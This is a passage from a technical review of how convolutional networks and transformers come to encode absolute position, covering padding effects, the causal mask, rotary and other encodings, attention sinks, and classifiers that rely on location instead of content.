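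In their 2021 study of global pooling, Islam and colleagues tested this idea with a ResNet-18. They placed a small photograph in one cell of a black grid and trained the network to identify the cell. The last convolutional layer had one channel for each cell, and the pooled averages served directly as the scores for the possible answers. A second version shuffled the pooled channels at random before a final linear layer. They also trained both versions to name the object. With zero padding, the accuracies were:

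| Task | Channel order | 3×3 grid | 5×5 grid | 7×7 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cell | Fixed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the cell | Shuffled | 78.8% | 37.8% | 21.4% |
| Name the object | Fixed | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| Name the object | Shuffled | 73.6% | 72.2% | 69.9% |

Replicated and reflected padding gave almost the same results. Islam and colleagues conclude that position information depends mainly on the order of the channels, while object information largely does not. The results support the claim about position well, but the contrast with objects partly reflects the number of possible answers. There were always ten kinds of object, whereas the number of cells grew from 9 to 49. On the smallest grid, where the numbers are nearly equal, the shuffled network identified the cell correctly slightly more often than the object. On the largest grid, it still identified the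 correct cell 21.4% of the time, well above the 2% expected from guessing, so some position information survived the shuffling.

Training a network to find the cell encourages it to encode the cell's location, so Islam and colleagues also tested networks trained for other tasks. They froze one ResNet-18 trained to classify photographs and another trained to label pixels, and trained only a small read-out on top of each. The read-outs could still recover location after pooling in both networks. As before, shuffling the channels removed most of this information.

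### Counting the filters that detect borders

The border detectors that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues call padding aware neurons suggest how much of a network's capacity goes into this signal. They are hard to find because zeros next to a picture form a straight edge, and many filters respond to straight edges anywhere. The researchers therefore used two comparisons based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

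The first comparison is between a filter's activations along one border and all its activations in the interior. An ordinary edge detector can pass this test, since most of the interior contains no edges. The second comparison uses only the highest or lowest interior activations, taking as many as there are cells along the border. This relies on the assumption that the interior of the pictures contains at least as many edges as one border does. A filter counts as padding aware if it scores above 0.5 in both comparisons for at least one border. One filter in ResNet-50 scored 0.53 for the top border in the first comparison but 0 in the second, so it was an ordinary edge detector.

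The share of filters that met this criterion ranged from 1.7% in GoogLeNet to 2.7% in MobileNetV3. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that such filters make up "at least 1.5%-3%" of the filters in deep convolutional networks. Calling this a minimum is reasonable, because the threshold is strict and the method misses filters that receive the border signal from an earlier layer. But the comparisons are less reliable on the small feature maps of late layers, and 30 of ResNet-50's 81 detectors came from a single late layer. The estimate also rests on only three networks, which is a narrow basis for a claim about deep convolutional networks in general.

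### The dispute over measurement

In *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that the read-out is too unreliable to compare networks. They trained five networks for each kind of padding and applied the read-out to each, using the central spot as the target. For ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.33 with zero padding, 0.29 with reflected padding and 0.35 with replicated pixels, but the standard deviations were around 0.2. Repeated read-outs from the same network varied by a similar amount.

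The read-out also gave implausible results. For VGG-19 with zero padding, the correlation fell from 0.52 before training to 0.14 after, even though padding affected the trained network's features much more than the untrained network's. Islam and colleagues obtained 0.81 for the closely related VGG-16 with the same kind of target. This gap suggests that the score depends heavily on details of the set-up. The gap doesn't undermine the basic finding of 2020, since chance variation in the read-out can't plausibly produce a correlation of 0.99 on blank images.

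Lin and colleagues propose a measure that requires no training. They cut crops from 480 large satellite images, so that they knew what lay beyond the edge of each crop. They then ran each crop through the network twice, once with its real surroundings and once with ordinary padding. For each location i in a layer they computed

P(i) = average over images of |F_real(i) − F_padded(i)|,

where F_real and F_padded are the features from the two runs. Their main score divides the mean of P over all locations by the standard deviation of the padded features across locations. It therefore compares the effect of padding with the normal variation in the features.

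The table shows their scores for trained VGG-19 networks next to the earlier read-out scores for the five-layer VGG. The networks and units differ, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Padding | Read-out correlation, five-layer VGG | Padding effect, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| Circular | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Replicated | 0.22 | 1.25 |
| Reflected | 0.21 | 1.20 |
| None | 0.20 | 0 |

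Zero padding stands out in the read-out column, while all kinds of padding have about the same effect in the other column. Before training, the effect in VGG-19 was 0.07 with zero padding and about 0 with the others. It rose sharply in the first ten passes through the training data and kept growing in the later layers until training ended. When Lin and colleagues padded with fresh random numbers that resembled the nearby values, the effect still reached 1.24. They conclude that the position signal comes mainly from training, and that networks develop it because it helps them learn.

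The growth during training is clear, but it may not all be position information, because P averages absolute differences and so counts disturbances that have no consistent pattern. If padding raises a feature by 1 in half the images and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average change is 0, but P is 1. Reflected or random padding may misrepresent the surroundings differently in each image. Lin and colleagues also warn that the score depends on the architecture, so it cannot show which architecture holds more position information.

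The score is also 0 for any network without padding, even if its answers depend on location. Lin and colleagues' results include such a case, from repeating a test by Kayhan and van Gemert in which a network has to determine whether a red square is to the left of a green one. In the training images, the squares' vertical position also indicated the answer. An unpadded network scored 100% when this link held and 3% when the researchers reversed it.

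They also found a flaw in the test. Full convolution with zero padding had reached 89% accuracy on the reversed images, but only because the zeros matched the black background. On a grey background, the zeros formed a visible frame and accuracy fell to 5%.

### Readable information need not be used

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Suppose a classifier computes the score for a class as w · z, where z is the feature vector and w is the weight vector for that class. Suppose also that moving an object by p places adds p·u to z, for some fixed direction u. A probe that computes u · z can recover p. The class score changes by p(w · u), so if w is perpendicular to u, the position has no effect on the score even though the probe can read it.

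Researchers can test whether a network uses position information by removing that information and checking whether the output changes. In the study of global pooling, Islam and colleagues tested a DeepLabv3 network trained on street scenes this way. They ranked its 2,048 channels by how much each channel's pooled activation differed between images and their mirror images, then set the highest-ranked channels to zero. Removing the top 100 lowered the network's score from 74.0% to 71.9%, compared with 73.4% for 100 random channels. Removing the top 500 lowered it to 64.7%, compared with 70.5% for 500 random channels.

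Mirroring an image also reverses the shapes in it, so a channel could rank highly because it detects cars that face left. To address this, the researchers also mirrored the network's filters, and found a similar pattern. Another problem is that channels with large activations have more room to change, and removing them might do more damage than removing random channels even if they had nothing to do with position.

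Islam and colleagues also ran a more specific test that is less open to this objection. They used images with pedestrians only on the left or only on the right to identify channels that responded more to one side. Removing the ten most left-specific channels lowered the score for the left half of the image by 0.6 points, while removing the ten most right-specific ones lowered it by 0.08. The effect is small, but it is what we would expect if the network uses these channels to interpret a particular side.

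Classifiers depend on the border signal less visibly. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues disabled the padding-aware neurons in ResNet-50, few labels changed, but the class probabilities shifted. The average probability fell by more than 5% for 111 classes, only one of which was an animal, the English foxhound. It rose by more than 5% for 99 classes, all but five of which were animal species or breeds. The border signal had therefore lowered the probability of many animals and raised that of many objects. The researchers suggest that photographers may frame animals more carefully, which keeps them away from the edge, but did not test this.

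### Evidence from image generators

Image generators give clearer evidence that networks use position information, because they have to put things in the right place and the random noise they start from contains no information about where that is.

Xu and colleagues removed the padding from three generators and then supplied coordinates explicitly through a sinusoidal encoding, which uses sine and cosine waves to give each location its own code. The table lists the distance between generated and real images (lower is better). The first row uses a different distance measure from the other two.

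| Generator and subject | With zero padding | Without padding | Without padding, with explicit coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, faces | 5.68 | 6.13 | 5.86 |
| PGGAN, faces | 4.15 | 8.53 | 5.69 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms | 19.07 | 31.24 | 17.93 |

The last column matters most because it shows that adding coordinates repaired much of the damage from removing padding, which suggests that much of the damage came from losing position information. Removing padding harmed StyleGAN2 the least, probably because it starts from a learned four-by-four grid that already distinguishes locations. When Xu and colleagues filled this grid with a single repeated value, the padded generator still drew similar structures along the borders of every image, while the unpadded one covered the whole image with a uniform colour or pattern.

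For diffusion models, the padding-only theory of Kamb and Ganguli makes the effect of the border explicit. Suppose that the noisy image equals the clean one multiplied by s, plus random noise with variance v. To estimate the clean value of a pixel, their model compares the noisy patch q around it with patches p from the training images. Each training patch receives a weight

w_p ∝ exp(−‖q − s·p‖² / 2v),

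and the estimate is the weighted average of the patches' central pixels. Training patches that resemble the noisy patch therefore count most.

The model's information about location depends on which training patches enter the average. If the network is fully equivariant, the patches may come from anywhere in the training images, so an eye can appear in the corner of a generated image. With zero padding, a patch that overlaps the border contains a strip of zeros that shows where the border is. Corner patches then match only corner patches, and edge patches match only patches with the same overlap. Interior patches can still match any interior patch. Because each denoising step works on the result of the previous one, structure that begins at the border can influence the interior in later steps.

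The theory's predictions closely matched the images from trained residual networks. The median r², where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.94 for handwritten digits, 0.96 for faces and 0.90 for both clothing and small photographs. Kamb and Ganguli also trained residual networks with circular padding, which removes the border. For handwritten digits, both the theory and these networks then produced images that looked more like textures of pen strokes than single digits in a definite place.

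*Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2019) describes a model that fills in an image from a sample of its pixels. A version with a large receptive field and zero padding learned that the digits in its training images were always centred. The model was not explicitly trained to learn where digits appear, but the centre was a reliable guess on those images. The researchers suspected that it found the centre by measuring the distance to the padded border, and circular padding helped to prevent this.

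## How do transformers obtain absolute position?

Convolutional networks have to infer absolute position from the edges of their input. Early transformers received it directly, through a signal added for each token's index. Many later transformers receive only the offsets between tokens, which should hide absolute position. In language models, however, the causal mask makes it recoverable, with the first token serving as a reference point, much as the padded border does for a convolutional network.

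### One vector for each index

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has learned encodings. Training produces one vector p_i for each index i up to a maximum length, as *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes, and the model adds it to the vector e_i for the token at that index:

x_i = e_i + p_i.

Every later layer then receives content and index mixed together. Writing A for the product of the query and key matrices, and leaving out a constant scale factor, the attention score between a query at i and a key at j has four parts:

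x_iᵀ A x_j = e_iᵀ A e_j + e_iᵀ A p_j + p_iᵀ A e_j + p_iᵀ A p_j.

The first part compares the contents of the two tokens. The second lets a token attend to a particular position regardless of which token is there. A head, which is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer, could therefore learn to look at the third token of every text.

A model with learned encodings has no vector for an index beyond its maximum length. The sinusoidal encoding of Vaswani and colleagues avoids this by computing the vector from the index i. The vector contains the pair sin(iθ_k), cos(iθ_k) for each of d/2 frequencies θ_k = 10000^(−2k/d), where d is the length of the vector and k runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. Each pair acts like a clock hand that turns as i increases. The fastest hand goes round about every six tokens and the slowest takes nearly 63,000, so together they identify any index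 in a text of ordinary length.

### Schemes that supply only offsets

ALiBi ("attention with linear biases") subtracts a penalty from each attention score and leaves the token vectors unchanged. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) writes the penalty for a query at position i and an earlier key at position j as m(i − j), where the slope m is a constant. If m is one half, a token four places before the query loses 2 from its score, wherever the query is in the text. The language model T5 uses a more flexible version, which looks up a learned bias for each distance and treats all distances above a threshold alike.

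Rotary encoding, or RoPE, became the most common choice in open language models. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. Take one such pair, in which the query's arrow has length |q| and angle a, and the key's arrow has length |k| and angle b. RoPE turns the query at position m by an angle mθ and the key at position n by nθ. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so

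score = |q||k| cos((a + mθ) − (b + nθ)) = |q||k| cos(a − b + (m − n)θ).

The two positions affect the score only through their offset, m − n. A query at position 5 and a key at position 3 get the same score as they would at positions 105 and 103. The full score is the sum of one such term for each pair of numbers. Each pair has its own θ, usually from the same schedule of frequencies as the sinusoidal encoding.

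This derivation covers the scores before the softmax. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentiated scores, and the causal mask determines how many scores enter that sum.

### How a causal mask lets a head count

Take a head that gives every token the same score, and suppose that its value is 1 for the first token and 0 for all others. The token at position t may attend to t tokens, itself included, so each of them gets the weight 1/t. Only the first contributes to the weighted sum, and the output is

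o_t = (1/t) · 1 + (1/t) · 0 + … + (1/t) · 0 = 1/t.

| Position t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Without the mask, every token would average over all T tokens of the text and the output would be 1/T everywhere.

A transformer layer follows attention with a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and can turn u = 1/t into the index. One way to do it is

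t = 1 + 2·max(0, 1 − u) + 4·max(0, 1/2 − u) + 6·max(0, 1/3 − u) + …

For u = 1/3 the terms are 1, 4/3, 2/3 and then zeros, which sum to 3. Each max term is one hidden unit, so 99 units are enough for the first 100 positions. The next attention layer can compute offsets from the indices. If it builds the query (−n, 1) at position n and the key (1, m) at position m, their dot product is m − n, which is ALiBi's penalty with a slope of 1. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) prove in general that the first layer of a causal transformer without positional encodings can recover absolute position, and that all later layers can then implement a relative encoding.

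The theorem shows what a transformer could do with suitable weights. In this construction, however, the outputs at positions t and t + 1 differ by only 1/(t(t + 1)), about 0.0001 at position 100, so the model needs increasingly large weights to tell later positions apart. For this reason, *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) treats such a signal as weaker than explicit absolute encodings.

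The head also has to recognise the first token. If all tokens are identical, averaging any number of them gives the same vector, so every position has the same output. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves this for causal transformers without encodings. *StableMask* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that relative encodings don't help, because the weights still sum to one. It found that models with only relative encodings did poorly on tasks that required absolute position in sequences of identical tokens, and concluded that such encodings cannot capture enough information about absolute position. This conclusion is too broad for ordinary text, whose tokens differ. Many language models also put the same special marker at the start of every text, which provides the recognisable first token that the 1/t construction requires.

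### Language models trained without encodings

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained language models with each kind of encoding and with none. They measured perplexity, which expresses a model's average uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens. The first two columns below are for causal models, one with 247 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles and one with 1.3 billion trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The last column is for a bidirectional model, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same column are comparable.

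| Encoding | Causal, Wikipedia | Causal, Pile | Bidirectional, Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned | 20.42 | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal | 20.16 | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 | 4.00 |

The causal models were always slightly worse without positional encodings, but on the Pile their perplexity gap to models with ALiBi shrank from 2.21 at 125 million parameters to 0.59 at 1.3 billion.

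The bidirectional model failed because it had neither a causal mask nor a positional encoding to supply word order. Every hidden token also enters such a model as the same vector, so without positions it must make the same prediction for every gap in a text.

To test whether the causal model had recovered position, Haviv and colleagues froze the 1.3-billion-parameter models and trained a separate two-layer probe on each of their 24 layers to predict a token's index, from 0 to 1,023. On the model without encodings, the first layer's probe did no better than chance. Within four layers, the probes predicted position more accurately than those on the ALiBi model, and by the middle layers they were about as accurate as those on the model with learned encodings. All the models lost much of this information in their last layers. The probes were most accurate near the beginning of a text and less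 accurate further on, as one would expect from a signal like 1/t.

The ALiBi model scores low because its attention heads penalise distance, so they average mostly over recent tokens. Soon after the start of the text, the number of those tokens no longer depends on the current token's position.

Haviv and colleagues also tested whether the model uses word order. They shuffled all the tokens before a chosen token, and the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. They take this as evidence that the model uses the positional information it acquires. The result shows that the model depends on order, but shuffling changes both relative and absolute positions, so the test can't show which of the two mattered.

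### Where the signal lies

Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the model counts each token's predecessors. Later work has investigated how the model represents this count, and has mostly found that it comes from attention's averaging, which works without a special first token.

*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a probe can read position from an untrained network with random weights, even when the inputs are random vectors. The probe was more accurate when the network had more layers. Attention in such a network is nearly even, so the output at position t is roughly the mean of t independent vectors, and its variance is proportional to 1/t. The head that counts from the first token produces the same function of position. The paper uses this to explain two of the earlier results. The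 probe is imprecise at late positions because the variance levels off there, and in a bidirectional model the variance is the same at every position, so it doesn't indicate position. In a fully trained model, the lowest layer still followed the predicted curve, but higher layers departed from it.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) traces position information to the similarity between outputs at nearby positions. The output at position 5 averages over the same tokens as the output at position 4, plus one more. If the value vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions s and t, with s before t, is √(s/t). It is 0.89 for positions 4 and 5, 0.82 for 4 and 6, and 0.5 for 4 and 16. The similarity between two tokens' outputs therefore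 indicates how near the tokens are.

Zuo and colleagues scored this pattern by how often the nearer of two earlier tokens was the more similar one, which would happen half the time by chance. They trained small models without position encodings on four digit-string tasks, including addition and reversal. The trained models scored between 0.48 and 0.58 before any attention, 0.96 to 0.98 after two layers, and 0.76 to 0.85 after the sixth and final layer. The lengths of the vectors, which reflect Chi and colleagues' variance, kept their order much less well in trained models, and in one example the order was reversed in the last layer. Zuo and colleagues conclude that variance alone may not be enough for accurate position information. But their inputs were no longer than about 30 tokens, and similarity, like variance, distinguishes positions less clearly as length increases. For example, positions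 100 and 101 have a cosine similarity of 0.995.

The two accounts are closer than this makes them sound. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, analyse a causal transformer with no learned parameters at all, in which each layer adds the attention output to the token's own vector. After one layer, the normalised similarity between a token at i and an earlier one at j is

g(i) / (h(i) h(j)),

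where h(j) is the length of the vector at position j and g(i) does not depend on j. The length h(j) shrinks as j grows, which is the variance effect. Dividing by it makes later keys score higher, which is the similarity effect. If the input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the fifth token's similarity to the first four comes to 0.104, 0.118, 0.129 and 0.138. The preference for nearby tokens is faint after one layer. It became clearer in later layers of their simulation, and much stronger in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they trained without encodings, where the learned weights amplified it.

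Researchers still disagree about what kind of position models without position encodings represent. Haviv and colleagues describe it as absolute, since a probe can recover the index. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns between models of about 107 million parameters and found that those without encodings most resembled models with T5's relative scheme and least resembled models with sinusoidal or rotary encodings. Kim and colleagues classify the pattern as neither absolute nor relative, because attention scores at a fixed offset still vary with location but lack the symmetry that absolute encodings produce. The first two findings are compatible, because a network can hold an index and use it to compute offsets, as in the second theorem. Attention patterns show only what the heads do on particular tasks, so they can miss position information that a probe detects and that the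 heads could use if a different task rewarded it.

### What the mask does to rotary encodings

A similar leak appears in models that do have a relative encoding. Suppose that a token's exponentiated score halves with each step back, so that the scores depend only on the offset. The token's weight on itself is then

1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^(t−1)),

which is 1 at position 1, then 0.667, 0.571, 0.533 and 0.516, and practically 0.5 from the tenth token on. The numerator depends only on the offset, but the number of terms in the denominator depends on t. The effect is large for the first few tokens and then fades, more slowly if the head looks further back.

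Kim and colleagues tested whether attention scores depend on more than the offset between tokens in three language models with RoPE: Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. They averaged the scores over 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and subtracted the mean score for each offset. If the scores depended on offset alone, the results should be close to zero. In every layer shown except the first, they found differences of up to about 1, most noticeably at the first few keys. The scores themselves typically ranged from −10 to 10. The lack of a pattern in the first layer fits the explanation that the causal mask produces it, because that layer's scores come from vectors that masked attention has not yet altered. The pattern also disappeared in a simulation without the mask.

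In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured the size of the leak. They fitted each head's scores with a separate free parameter for every offset, then calculated how much more of the variance the absolute positions explained. Averaged over heads, absolute positions explained an additional 1.4% of the variance in Llama-3.2-3B, 1.5% in Qwen-2.5-3B and 1.8% in Mistral-7B. The figure was between 25% and 31% for queries among the first five tokens, and under 2% beyond the first 25.

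When Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from the trained models, the leak fell to 35% of its original size in Llama, 9% in Qwen and 12% in Mistral. They attribute the part that disappeared to the softmax denominator and the rest to position-dependent content in the token vectors. This split is only approximate, because the models were trained with the mask and removing it changes all their activations. The leak is also measured on scores before the softmax, which a layer's own denominator cannot affect, so the part that disappeared must include effects passed on from earlier layers.

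The leak has no single location in the network. Deleting the direction that best predicted position in a smaller Llama model reduced the leak by 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attended most to the first token reduced it by 8%, while switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17%.

Some recent language models have no position encoding in part of the network. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from RoPE, first to a version that rotates only some of the pairs, and most recently to no encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, alternates these layers with ones that mix information mostly locally.

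A common type of local layer attends only to a sliding window of the last w tokens. If it attends to them evenly, its outputs at two positions d apart share a fraction 1 − d/w of their terms, at any point in the text. With a window of 64, outputs at neighbouring positions share 63 of 64 terms, and outputs 32 tokens apart share half. The outputs of a layer that averages over the whole text differ much less between nearby positions. At position 1,000, the output shares about 99% of its terms with the output ten tokens earlier. According to Dawes and colleagues, Puvvada and colleagues (2025) could read absolute position from models in which every layer attends to the whole text without position encodings, but not from models that alternate such layers with sliding-window layers. So Haviv and colleagues' result may not carry over to the newest designs.

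### The first token as a landmark

Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, while every later token can attend to it. Its vector in each layer therefore depends on no other token. If every text begins with the same start marker, this vector is the same in all of them. Ruscio and colleagues found that it was identical across eight texts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. It was also about 14 times as long as a typical vector from the middle of a text.

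Many heads direct a large share of their attention to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes this to the causal mask: a head's attention weights must sum to one, so any attention it doesn't need has to go somewhere, and the first token is a convenient place because all later tokens can attend to it and it takes in nothing from them.

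A sink could also make counting more precise. Suppose a head's exponentiated score is 100 for the first token and 1 for every other token. At position t, the weight on the first token is then 100/(99 + t), which is 0.5025 at position 100 and 0.5 at position 101. That gap is about 25 times as large as the gap between 1/100 and 1/101, which would be the weights if all the scores were equal. Trained models might not use their sinks this way, but the start marker does contribute to the leak. After removing the mask from Llama-3.2-3B, Ruscio and colleagues replaced the start marker's input vector with that of a random token, and the remaining leak at the first five positions fell by 40%.

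Researchers disagree about whether the attention sink is tied to the first position or to the start token. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token eight positions to the right, the strongest head's average attention to the token at its new position reached 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral. They conclude that the sink follows the token. But the first position still received 0.59 in Llama, and Qwen has a sink there without using a start token. In GPT-2, the sink depends on position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* traces it to the learned embedding for the first position, whose key matches a constant part of the queries.

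*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) separates the two more cleanly by inserting a fixed token at a chosen place throughout pretraining. When this token was near the start of the text, it replaced the first token as the sink, but from about the sixteenth place onwards the first token remained the sink. This suggests that a sink forms on a token that is both early and easy to recognise.

The mask also makes the influence of early tokens accumulate across layers, because deeper layers attend to tokens that have already absorbed information from the tokens before them. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* describes this bias towards the beginning as competing with the bias towards recent tokens that ALiBi and RoPE introduce.

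### Image patches

Vision transformers usually have no causal mask, because an image has no natural reading order, so they depend on an explicit encoding. The original design adds a learned vector to each patch. A 224 by 224 pixel image with patches 16 pixels wide gives a grid of 14 by 14 patches, which requires 196 vectors. If the image size changes, the model has to interpolate between them.

The vectors enter only once, before the first layer, but each layer adds its output to what it received. After L layers, patch i has the vector

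x_i^(L) = e_i + p_i + (the sum of all the layers' updates).

The encoding p_i therefore stays in the sum unless some update cancels it, and a late layer can still read the patch's coordinates.

Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, measured how much positional information remains in the output. For each image, they fitted a linear probe to about 2.5% of the patches, then tested whether it could predict the coordinates of other patches. Most photographs have real gradients from top to bottom, so they used microscope images of uniform materials and random noise. The score, R², is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a probe that does only as well as always guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse.

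| Model | Encoding | Trained with labels or captions? | Microscope images | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (small) | Learned | No | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3 (small) | RoPE | No | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Masked autoencoder | Learned | No | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Segment Anything | Learned | In its second stage | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet classifier | Learned | Yes | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| CLIP | Learned | Yes | 0.12 | −0.06 |
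| EVA-02 | RoPE | Yes | 0.09 | −0.10 |

The training task mattered more than the encoding. Models that learned from unlabelled images kept the coordinates, while those that learned to name or caption whole images mostly did not. Segment Anything, which outlines objects, started from a masked autoencoder, so its high score may come from either stage of training. A classifier with a low score at the output may still have used the coordinates in an earlier layer and then discarded them.

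The way position information changes across layers depends on the encoding. In DINOv2, it was spread across many channels at first and weakened in most of them with depth, although position could be recovered about equally well at every layer with a probe that used all channels. In DINOv3, the channels became more positional with each layer because RoPE is applied in every layer. Both models ended with a few channels whose values formed an almost purely positional gradient across the image. As a result, some microscope images were segmented by location instead of material, and Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced the encodings to prevent this.

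DINOv3's score is surprising because its designers chose a relative encoding partly to keep position out of the features, and it has no causal mask that could let position back in. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to output the coordinates of each cell in a fixed grid of random numbers. The layer succeeded with learned, sinusoidal and rotary (RoPE) encodings, but not with ALiBi or no encoding. They suggest that RoPE's slowest rotations can represent position across the whole image. However, the grid never changed, so a layer with RoPE might have learned to recognise each cell by its neighbours. DINOv3 could not have done this, because it was scored on fresh noise.

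Transformers could also obtain absolute position in two other ways. A patch at the left edge has no neighbours to its left, so the offsets available to it differ from those of a central patch, as with the borders of an unpadded convolution. Vision transformers also often include extra tokens that belong to no patch. If the model leaves these tokens' keys unrotated, the attention score between one of these tokens and a patch at position m depends on m itself. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

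Many vision models, including DINOv2, CLIP and Segment Anything, still use learned position vectors, while DINOv3 and EVA-02 use RoPE. The usual two-dimensional form of RoPE is axial RoPE, which rotates one part of each query and key according to the patch's row and another part according to its column. ALiBi appears mainly in specialised vision models, such as some for satellite images.

Vision transformers can also learn without position encodings. In *Active Spatial Guidance*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) trained such models on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and found them less accurate than models with encodings. Adding a second training objective, predicting each patch's row and column from its final vector, made them more accurate than models with learned or rotary encodings. A network without encodings is fully equivariant to reordering its patches, so it can infer their coordinates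 only from what they contain, such as sky in the upper rows of a photograph.

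## When do supervised models use location in place of content?

A network can encode position information without using it. Researchers test whether a classifier relies on location in place of content by training it on data in which both indicate the right answer, then rearranging the test data so that they indicate different answers. A classifier that relies on content keeps its accuracy, while one that relies on location gives the answer that went with the new location in training.

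### Two coloured blocks

Kayhan and van Gemert ran a test of this kind with a red block and a green block, each 4 pixels wide, on a black square 32 pixels wide. Red is to the left of green in class 1 and to the right of it in class 2. Only this order defines the class, but in the training images the blocks were also near the top in class 1 and near the bottom in class 2 (on average 8 pixels from the edge). The researchers trained four-layer convolutional networks with global max pooling on 2,000 images, then tested them on 1,000 new images with the same link between class and height, and on copies of those images with the heights swapped. The table gives the average accuracy over ten repetitions.

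| Convolution | Heights as in training | Heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Valid (no padding) | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Same, zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Same, circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full, zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The two sets differ only in height, so a network that ignores height must score the same on both. Guessing would score 50%, so the unpadded network's 0.2% on the swapped images means it classified nearly all of them by height. The network with ordinary zero padding mostly did the same, and got only about one swapped image in twelve right.

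Circular padding removed the reliance on height completely. The black background also wraps without a seam, so the image offers no landmark. But wrapping makes the real task harder, because on a ring each block is to the left of the other. If red is in column 4 and green is in column 24, shifting everything 10 columns to the right moves red to column 14 and wraps green round to column 2. This changes the class, but a network that ignores such shifts has to give the same answer. If all pairs of columns are equally likely and green lies a fraction d of the way round the ring to the right of red, then red is the left-hand block in a share 1 − d of the possible placements. The best guess is right with probability max(d, 1 − d), which averages 3/4 over all values of d. On this assumption, an accuracy of 73.7% is about as well as a network with circular padding can do.

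Full convolution also gave equal scores, and they were higher because it doesn't join the left edge to the right. The equal scores depended on the padded zeros matching the black background. *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* repeated the test on a grey background, and the network's output depended on height again.

The 89.7% score also indicates how hard the intended task was. Networks that could not use height got about one image in ten wrong. Those that could made almost no errors on images like the training ones, so height was in practice the more accurate rule for them.

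### Location against shape

A network may ignore content even in photographs, which have far more of it than two blocks do. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) enlarged the photographs in CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small images, to 224 by 224 pixels and then changed one pixel in each. The pixel's position and colour varied slightly around values specific to the image's class.

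VGG-16 and ResNet-101 both classified new images almost perfectly when the added pixel matched the class. With a pixel from another class, their accuracy fell to chance or below. Without any added pixel, accuracy was also close to chance, though ResNet-101 did somewhat better than VGG-16. *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2019) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which the pixel was identical in all images of a class. Swapping the pixels between classes reduced accuracy to zero.

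The network came to rely on the pixel even when it had already learned to classify the photographs by content. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers first trained VGG-16 to about 90% accuracy on the unaltered photographs, and then continued training with the pixel. Afterwards, its accuracy on photographs without the pixel was close to chance, so it had lost most of its ability to recognize the objects. In another experiment, only three of the ten classes had a pixel. The network learned the other seven from their content, with nearly 90% accuracy, but still depended on the pixel for those three. Making the pixel less reliable reduced this dependence. When 90% of the training images had the pixel, accuracy without it was about 70%.

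These experiments do not isolate the effect of location, because the pixel's colour also differed between classes and no test varied the two separately. This is less of a concern for VGG-16, whose dense layers can distinguish locations directly, than for ResNet-101, which ends in global pooling.

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, compared a network with people on a similar problem. They drew figures out of coloured patches and sorted them into five classes. Each class had its own overall shape and one patch of a particular colour where no other class had a patch. A ResNet-50 trained on these figures classified them mostly by the patch when patch and shape indicated different classes, though it scored above chance from the shape alone. When only 80% of the training images had a meaningful shape, the network relied almost exclusively on the patch. Earlier training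 designed to make it favour shape did not prevent this, even when the researchers froze every layer but the last.

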